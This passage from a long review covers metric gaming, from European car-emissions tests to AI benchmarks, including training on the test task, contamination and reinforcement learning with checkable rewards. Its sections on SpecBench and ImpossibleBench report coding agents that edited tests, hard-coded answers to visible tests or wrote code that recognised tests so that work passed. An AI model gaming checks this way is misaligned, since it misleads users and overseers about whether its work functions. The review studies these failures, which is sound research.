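|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 100 | 69 | −31% |
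| Road | 109 | 98 | −10% |

About two-thirds of the laboratory improvement in emissions did not appear in road driving. Real drivers face hills, traffic and cold weather, so a gap between laboratory and road results is not by itself evidence of gaming. But the gap should not keep growing if those conditions stay much the same.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that gaming probably left car buyers better off, even those it fooled. Gaming is cheaper for manufacturers than building more efficient cars, and buyers share the saving through lower prices. The main cost was the extra carbon dioxide, which Reynaert and Sallee valued at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Buyers therefore have little reason to punish a manufacturer for gaming, so regulators can't rely on them to do the checking.

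In 2017 the EU introduced a more realistic emissions test. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that the gap between real-world and official emissions for cars registered in 2021 was 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, smaller than under the old test. But the gap may be growing again. An analysis by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), described in e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, found that it rose in Germany from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. The ICCT used different data from the EU, so the rise within its estimates is more informative than how they differ from the EU figures.

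### Who recorded the number, and who checked it

| Target | Who recorded it | Independent check | Link between the measured act and the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour limit | Hospitals | Patient surveys and death records, but no systematic audit | Shorter waits probably prevent some deaths |
| Gavi payments | Governments | Household surveys and some audits of clinic records | Very close: a vaccine protects the child |
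| Rwandan clinics | Clinics | Household survey | Close for vaccination, less certain for visits |
| UK family doctors | The doctors themselves | Laboratory tests, for some indicators | Closer for controlled cholesterol than for documented advice |
| Job training | Training centres | Researchers' comparison with the programme's goal | A job on one date may not last |
| Car emissions | Test laboratories | Fuel purchases and, later, meters in cars | Close only if the saving also occurs on the road |

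Checking affects how much of a reported gain is real, even when the measured act is close to the benefit. That closeness affects how much a real gain is worth. Vaccination has the most direct benefit of anything in the table, yet nearly half the reported increase was missing from the surveys, because a government could report a vaccination that had not happened. A short hospital wait is less directly connected to health, but by 2011 hospitals were tracking each patient's time by computer, few of the times appear to be false, and the target seems to have saved lives.

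Independent record-keeping isn't enough either. Carmakers could design cars to do well under known test conditions without falsifying laboratory results.

The type of audit also affects what kinds of misreporting it can detect. Gavi's early auditors compared reported doses with clinic records, which can expose a government that exaggerates its clinics' figures but not a clinic that invents its own. A household survey can catch both. Europe now has an even broader check on cars, because new ones must carry a meter that records the fuel they actually use. A manufacturer would find it much harder to prepare for millions of ordinary drivers than to prepare one car for a laboratory. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) uses meter data from about 8 million cars.

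## Experiments that train AI models for a particular benchmark

Researchers can copy an AI model, train one copy for a benchmark and compare the two, whereas they can't rerun a school year without the exam. The researchers don't offer anyone a reward, so their experiments show how training for a benchmark changes a model, but not how often rewards lead developers to train for one.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model may contain a great deal of knowledge but still be poor at answering questions in the form a test requires. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. They can train on the test task at either stage, by mixing exam-style questions into the pretraining text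 or by fine-tuning on them.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models trained between 2021 and mid-2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They split the models into two groups at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention pretraining choices around then that could prepare models for benchmarks. Some developers added instructions and answers to the pretraining text. Others, including the makers of Llama 3, chose their mixture of text by checking its effect on benchmark scores.

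Newer models might score higher just because their developers used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. Extra computing power raises accuracy only above the level c, at a rate set by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

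The newer models led the older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same examples, which were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer and older models differed by half a point on each benchmark, which could be chance. The older models had gained much more from the training, and some that had scored no better than chance improved by more than 10 points.

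To test whether task training could create such a lead, the researchers used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each. The tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then gave both groups further task training, the difference fell to 0.6 points. Task training is therefore enough to produce a lead of this size. This doesn't prove that the newer models gained their lead the same way, because most developers don't publish their training data.

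### The same questions in another format

One experiment changed only how the researchers asked the questions in HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC Prize contests. In the usual version of both tests, the model never sees a list of options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Newer models had no detectable lead over older ones on this version. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

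The reverse happened on MMLU, which normally lists answer options. Without them, the newer models' lead over the older models fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models apparently knew little more but were better at answering multiple-choice questions.

Memorised test items are unlikely to explain these results, because a model that had memorised the answers would probably have done better in both formats. This may not be true of later models, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models now reproduce complete benchmark questions and answers.

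Multiple-choice technique can't explain the lead on GSM8K, because the model has to work out a number. Training an older model on 600,000 mathematics problems may well improve its mathematical ability.

The table adds five harder benchmarks. For these, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reused the models they had already fine-tuned, without collecting new training examples.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, in points | Size of difference after the same training | Clearly different from zero afterwards? |
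|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| ARC Challenge, with options | 12.0 | 1.4 | No |
| HellaSwag, with options | 11.4 | 0.9 | No |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

The remaining leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 could be real progress, or the training examples may have matched those tests poorly. For example, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead was 1.6 points and no longer clearly different from zero.

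They also estimated how much of the newer models' lead came from causes other than task training. For GSM8K, the estimate was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a lead of about 6 points from other causes is still possible. They assumed that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as adding task examples during pretraining, and that every model had enough task training that more would make no difference.

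Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to runners' altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone train at altitude, and the researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation before a test.

### Later work on equal preparation

All 56 models are now old. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, although these models also date from before 2025. Without extra training, the benchmarks often ranked the models differently. The average agreement between two rankings was 0.52 on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Fine-tuning each model for each benchmark raised the agreement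 to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none could have seen in training. Base models that predicted it well before fine-tuning tended to score well on the benchmarks afterwards. The fine-tuning therefore brought out differences that already existed. But a model that predicts text well may also learn new tasks quickly, so this doesn't show that the models could already do the tasks. The researchers call what they measure a model's "potential", which covers both existing ability and the ability to learn quickly.

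Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a way to prepare models without a large set of worked answers. It uses reinforcement learning in two steps:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task.
2. It answers each benchmark question 32 times and earns a reward for answers that match its own most common one. The researchers don't supply the correct answers.

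They applied these two steps in March 2026 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions that other teams had tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models had gone through the two steps, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several tuned versions.

A smaller experiment with a Llama model shows where the change came from. The table gives scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

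| | Published score | Score after the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Tuned model | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Tuned model's lead | 49.4 points | 5.8 points |

The gap narrowed nearly entirely because the starting model's score rose by 40 points. A model that reached 40% after practice with only one known answer probably already had some mathematical ability that its original score of 0.6% didn't reflect. The rest of the narrowing came from the tuned model, which scored about 4 points lower than its developers had reported. Wang and Heckel took the published scores from other papers but ran the later tests themselves, so differences in test set-up may account for some of the change.

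Practising on the benchmark's own questions could also have raised scores only on those questions. Wang and Heckel checked this by using half of MATH500 for practice and the other half for testing. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, which makes fitting to particular questions unlikely. But both halves come from one benchmark, so the check doesn't show whether the gains carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

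Rewarding agreement can also teach a model to repeat one answer whether or not it is right. When the researchers skipped the first step with a small model on a medical benchmark, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. Its answers almost always agreed with each other, but only 25% of the diagnoses were right.

One group of tuned models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, kept its lead. They were made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's worked solutions may contain methods that the smaller model could not have found by practising alone. Learning those methods would be a real gain in ability, though the evidence comes mainly from one family of models.

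Fine-tuning on worked answers can also give unstable results. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same small model on four sets of 1,000 examples, its MATH500 score varied by over 16 points. Their own method uses a single example, and changing that example moved the score by less than one point. So when an evaluator gives models the same training before comparing them, the result can depend heavily on which training the evaluator chose.

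### Training on near-copies of test questions

A developer can also train on questions that closely resemble those in a benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that share the logic of a test question but not its wording, so someone who learned to solve the example could also solve the question. Filters that look for matching text miss nearly all such examples.

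The researchers split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on copies or near-copies of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. The training answers included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark and training | Half used for training | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
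|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, near-copies | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded copies | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP (short programs), exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, near-copies | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems produced a large gain on those problems and almost none on the rest, as expected from memorisation. On MuSR, scores improved just as much on the unseen half as on the half used for training. A developer who held out half of MuSR as a check would have concluded that the whole gain was real, though the model might only have become better at MuSR-style questions.

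Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it reaches unseen questions from the same benchmark but not a related one. They acknowledge that two of their three related benchmarks were poor checks. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the one paired with MuSR, where guessing would score about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The one paired with ZebraLogic was ARC Challenge, which consists of science questions instead of logic puzzles. The third, HumanEval, is a much better match for MBPP because both are sets of short programming problems. Training on near-copies raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, so by the best of the three checks, the model had learned something of wider use.

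The gains came from more than practice on similar topics. Fine-tuning on other examples that resembled the test questions but did not share their logic barely changed scores on MuSR and MBPP and lowered them on ZebraLogic. But part of the gain from near-copies may come from distilling Claude's reasoning. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of that benchmark.

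In a further experiment with a smaller share of near-copies, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with near-copies of questions from one half of MuSR, four per question. On the unseen half, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone. The researchers based the 5% share on how often near-copies of MBPP problems appeared in Olmo 3's training data. That data contained no near-copies of MuSR questions, so the experiment shows that this share can raise scores but doesn't measure how much near-copies have inflated any published MuSR score.

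### Does training for one coding test help with others?

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of whether a model can fix 500 reported faults in real software, almost half of them from Django, a toolkit for building websites. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that other teams had tuned for this kind of task. According to published results, the tuning had raised their SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points.

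If the models had become better programmers, they should also have improved at other work on Django. In August 2026, the researchers reported results on three such tasks: writing a missing piece of code from a description, completing a half-written piece, and repairing a broken one. They also reported results on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. Across 28 comparisons with the original models, the tuned models did better in 10 and worse in 18.

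Six of the seven tuned models improved at writing missing code, by up to 4.7 points, or about 17 of the 359 test problems. But six got worse at repairs, even though SWE-bench is a test of repairing software. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

They also fine-tuned models on one Django task at a time. The table shows the percentage-point changes for a model with 32 billion parameters.

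| Trained on | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Completing | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Repairing | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |

Each model improved at the task it had practised. These gains are real and useful to anyone who needs that task done, but they are poor evidence that the models became better at programming in general.

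An unfamiliar format may have lowered the tuned models' scores on the new tasks, as it did for the older models on MMLU, so the losses don't prove that the models forgot how to program. Two of the seven publicly available models sometimes failed to follow the new tasks' instructions, and one of them dropped from 52.9% to 5.9% on writing missing code. Their developers had trained them to fix faults in many steps using software tools, while the Django tests required a single answer without tools. Giving the tuned and original models the same short practice in each format would show how much of the loss was real.

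Training on narrow material can also reduce broader learning if the total amount of training is fixed. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on equal amounts of text. One was given varied text throughout. For the first half of training, another was given a tenth of the usual examples, repeated ten times each, and a third was given text rewritten into more common words and forms. The researchers conclude that training data aligned with benchmarks raises narrow scores but limits wider generalisation. The repeated and simplified texts only imitate what a developer might do to prepare for a benchmark, so the experiment can't show how much generalisation a real developer's model would lose.

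### Familiarity or real skill?

Equal scores after equal training have two possible explanations, and the benchmark scores would be identical under both. Suppose an older model scores 40 and a newer one 60, and both score 62 after practising the task. The older model may already have been able to do the work but unfamiliar with the format, in which case its true ability was about 60 all along and the newer model's lead was score inflation. Or the practice may have taught the older model to do the work, in which case its ability rose from 40 to 62 and the newer model's lead was real until the older one caught up.

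An audit test could distinguish a change in capability from a change in only the measured score if the models took it before and after task training and its format differed from the one used in that training.

| Result on the audit test | If practice taught only the format | If practice taught the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | Newer and older models score the same | Newer models lead |
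| After practice | Older models score the same as before | Older models improve |

All the models would have to be able to handle the audit test's format, or that test would understate their ability too. Researchers could also train some older models on very easy questions in the benchmark's format, and others on hard material in a different format. If the easy questions alone closed the gap, the older models had lacked only familiarity with the format.

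Asking the MMLU questions without listed options comes close to such an audit test. The newer models' lead nearly vanished under those conditions, so most of it was probably familiarity with multiple choice. For the tuned mathematics models, the evidence also favours familiarity, because Wang and Heckel gave the base models only one correct answer to learn from. But reinforcement learning may also have taught the tuned models some mathematics, and nobody checked this with a test in a different format.

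The GSM8K result remains unsettled, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems could have taught both the format and the subject. The MBPP experiment suggests real skill, because training on near-copies also raised scores on HumanEval. Training on the test task can therefore inflate scores on one benchmark and produce real learning on another. Giving every model the same preparation removes a developer's advantage in both cases, so a model can look no better than its rivals even if its developer taught it something useful.

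### How far the results apply to larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 33 billion parameters, and none used the leading models of 2026. Size probably matters, because small models are the most likely to fail a test because they haven't practiced its format. The older models scored above chance on MMLU only with a fairly large amount of pretraining compute, but after 64,000 practice questions they needed only about a twentieth as much. Leading models can easily pick a letter from a list, so familiarity with a simple format should explain less of their scores.

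Training for one benchmark may improve performance on other tasks more when the model is large or its training covers many kinds of work. The coding experiments can't test this, because each model's extra training was narrow. But a leading developer can prepare a model for dozens of benchmarks at once, which could make it more capable in general or only better at the kinds of tasks it practised.

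Outside researchers would find it hard to run the same checks on leading models. Zhang and colleagues note that some companies don't easily allow others to fine-tune their commercial models. In an earlier version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) write that a developer may have trained on private task data. An evaluator without similar data could not give competing models the same preparation.

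## Experiments that reward the AI model itself for passing tests

Developers can also train a model by letting it attempt test questions and rewarding the attempts that pass. The condition for the reward then applies to the model instead of its developer. The reward is a number that the training program uses to determine which answers to make more likely, not money or some other incentive.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests. In a common version, each round has four steps:

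1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. A checking program gives each answer 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

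If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Questions that are far too hard for the model therefore have no effect, much as a threshold prize has no effect on students who start far below it.

### More frequent solutions or new ones?

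Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt, then:

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all the problems

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving another 40. Training could raise its pass@1 from 6% to 30% by raising the chance on each of the first 60 problems to 50%, or by leaving those unchanged and raising the chance on each of the other 40 to 60%.

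| | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 60% |
| Old solutions become more frequent | 30% | 60% |
| The model learns to solve new problems | 30% | 100% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that current reinforcement learning mostly raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce. They compared models before and after training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when allowed a few attempts per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, one starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

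In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

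The unseen problems work as an audit measure. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the rewarded problems and 15 on the unseen ones, so nearly all of the gain carried over. In the next 300 steps, it rose by another 16 points on the rewarded problems but only 3 on the unseen ones. Even if the model learned no new solutions, it became much more likely to solve a new problem of this kind at the first attempt, so the early gain is not score inflation.

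### What success in hundreds of attempts means

A model can reach a right answer by luck if it tries often enough. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability problems with only 30 possible answers. The starting model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem, but random guessing among 30 answers would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts.

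Luck probably doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is nearly impossible. They also read the starting model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On unfamiliar variants of five kinds of mathematics problem, the starting model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and the trained model solved 23%. With the threshold raised to four-fifths of attempts, the figures were 1% and 12%.

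The better measure depends on how someone will use the model. A programmer with a reliable automatic check can request 256 answers and keep one that works, so pass@256 matters. A user who gets one answer and can't check it needs a model that is usually right, so training that makes a rare solution common is a large improvement for that user, even if it adds no new ability.

### Evidence of newly solved problems

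Other researchers have found that training can produce new solutions under some conditions. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the range of problems a model can solve may shrink early in training, as the model repeats what already works, and then widen if training continues.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this with an artificial task in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for replacing groups of letters, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to one target letter. The starting model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

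The trained model solved the hard problems by combining steps. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so a model can go straight from "bae" to "a". These combined steps overtook single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, which supports the argument for training longer. But the problems were hard only because their step-by-step solutions exceeded a length limit, so the starting model may have had the rules it needed but not enough room to write out the solution.

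In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues reported a method for problems where every attempt fails. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then used reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five models. In 538 cases, a starting model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. The method made 226 of these solvable, but the total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

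Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with this method and fell by 0.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the method also uses a teacher's solutions, the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had found that learning from a stronger model's solutions could add new ones. The main comparison has no group that received the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

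Some of the 226 may be problems the models had simply failed to finish. One starting model, which DeepSeek built for reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt. That result is surprisingly poor and could mean a length limit cut off its answers.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the limit on tokens (words or pieces of words), being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in eight complete attempts. Where the limit was tight, most of the gain came from finishing. On problems where training had helped most at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

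Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of Yang's four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about 5 held up when Yang ran them again or read the solutions. The small number of new solutions is more striking because counting a problem as unsolved after only eight attempts makes new solutions easier to find.

Training has added more capability on some other tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a model that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. Given 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model couldn't, and failed on only one that the starting model solved. In *KARL* (2026), an agent for knowledge tasks did better with the best of two attempts than its starting model did with the best of 16. One possible reason is that the starting models had been trained on less of this work than of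 school mathematics, so there was more left to learn.

The average can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems through ordinary reinforcement learning. The model learned to solve some problems it had failed in 256 attempts, but as training went on, it failed more of the problems it used to solve.

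### Rewards that carry no information

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to identify right answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
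| Putting an answer in the requested format | 13.8 |
| Chance, like a coin toss | 21.4 |

Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by nearly three-quarters as much. Without the random-reward comparison, the whole 29.1 points would have looked like the result of learning from right answers. Llama and Olmo models mostly gained little or got worse when the reward was random or wrong.

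Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to training that made the Qwen model write computer code in its answers more often, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, more than 90% included code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so something else must have contributed to the 21.4-point gain.

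A random reward can strengthen a habit because training limits how much each update can change the model. If the limit is 20%, a word's probability can rise from 1% to only 1.2%, but from 90% to 100%. Shao and colleagues argue that the limit favours what the model already tends to write. Other researchers think the effect is too small to explain the gains.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed contamination as the explanation instead, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions in training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and often gave the right answer without seeing the full question. It completed none of the questions on a newer test.

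They then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Rewarding correct answers produced steady gains, but random rewards produced no reliable improvement. Part of the gain on MATH500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the starting model scored much higher without the standard chat format. This fits Wang and Heckel's equalised comparison, where a little practice removed most of the tuned models' lead.

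But contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised an Olmo model's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%.

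These results come from the best runs, and the typical gain was much smaller. In a related experiment with 16 runs, the best run's score rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause as unresolved. But a gain from random rewards can't come from learning which answers are right.

### When more optimisation makes the result worse

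A checker can also reward the wrong thing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in the 2022 paper mentioned earlier. They used a large model in place of human raters and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. As they optimised a language model for a smaller model's ratings, those ratings kept rising, but the large model's ratings rose at first and then fell.

The true reward followed the curve d(α − βd) for one method, choosing the best of many answers. Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10.

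Yue and colleagues' training run is a more recent but partial test. After 150 steps, the score on rewarded problems kept climbing while pass@1 on unseen problems levelled off, though it hadn't fallen by step 450. Their reward came from checking answers against known solutions, which is harder to exploit than an imitation of human ratings. Pass@256 did fall, so the extra training made the model worse in a way that pass@1 doesn't measure.

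### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) looked for the same problem in AI agents that write software. Its 30 programming tasks range from a data-reading tool of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written description and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combine those features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may require both at once.

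Nearly every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 or 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the best had some.

In the most extreme case, an agent first wrote a real compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent later wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because its visible score was higher. No model was learning from rewards here, but selecting for the visible score reduced the hidden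 score from 43% to zero, similar to the far end of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve.

Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" too broadly when they apply it to the whole gap. An agent can also fail a hidden test because it can't build a large program whose parts work together. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for a database task shrank from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could make the features work together when visible tests checked for it. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, which looks more like a lack of ability. No group of agents worked without visible tests, so the benchmark can't show how much those tests distorted the work.

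### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* avoids this ambiguity by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions describe a function that adds numbers, for example, a test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. Agents are told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passes has almost certainly broken those rules, however able it is.

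Models from 2025 often passed these tests, which they could do only by cheating. GPT-5 passed on 76% of one set of tasks based on real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the result it required. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. This is compatible with SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps, because greater skill helps an agent complete a task honestly when that is possible and find a trick when it isn't. The rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which they can complete honestly.

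Both benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show whether rewards during training caused the cheating. Zhao and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Thaman (2026), who found that the exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 13.9% after reinforcement learning.

On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but only 1% when told to stop and report any faulty test. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but it lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks because agents lost feedback they had been using honestly. Making the tests read-only restored those scores, but agents could still cheat by writing code that recognised a test.

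## AI leaderboards and prizes checked on fresh tasks

A leaderboard ranks AI models by their benchmark scores. First place usually brings no money directly, but it can help a developer win customers. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's rank correlates with its commercial adoption. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) says that rankings also influence what regulators examine. Neither paper measures how much a high rank is worth, and better models would attract more customers even if nobody ranked them.

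The leading models are so close that a little score inflation can change their order. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on a common scale of estimated ability. In late 2025 the ten best were within about 0.2 units of each other. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so first place was only about four months of progress ahead of tenth.

### Models that recite the test

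*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 paper, tested four public base models for contamination. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. If the model went on to write another question from the same test, with its options and correct answer, they counted that question as leaked. None of the leaked questions appeared in the input, and paraphrases did not count.

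One of the models, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from the Chinese company Baidu, solved a HumanEval programming problem and then wrote the next four in order, including the original misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. Reciting the questions in order suggests the training data contained the test files themselves, though it doesn't show whether Baidu included them on purpose.

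The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
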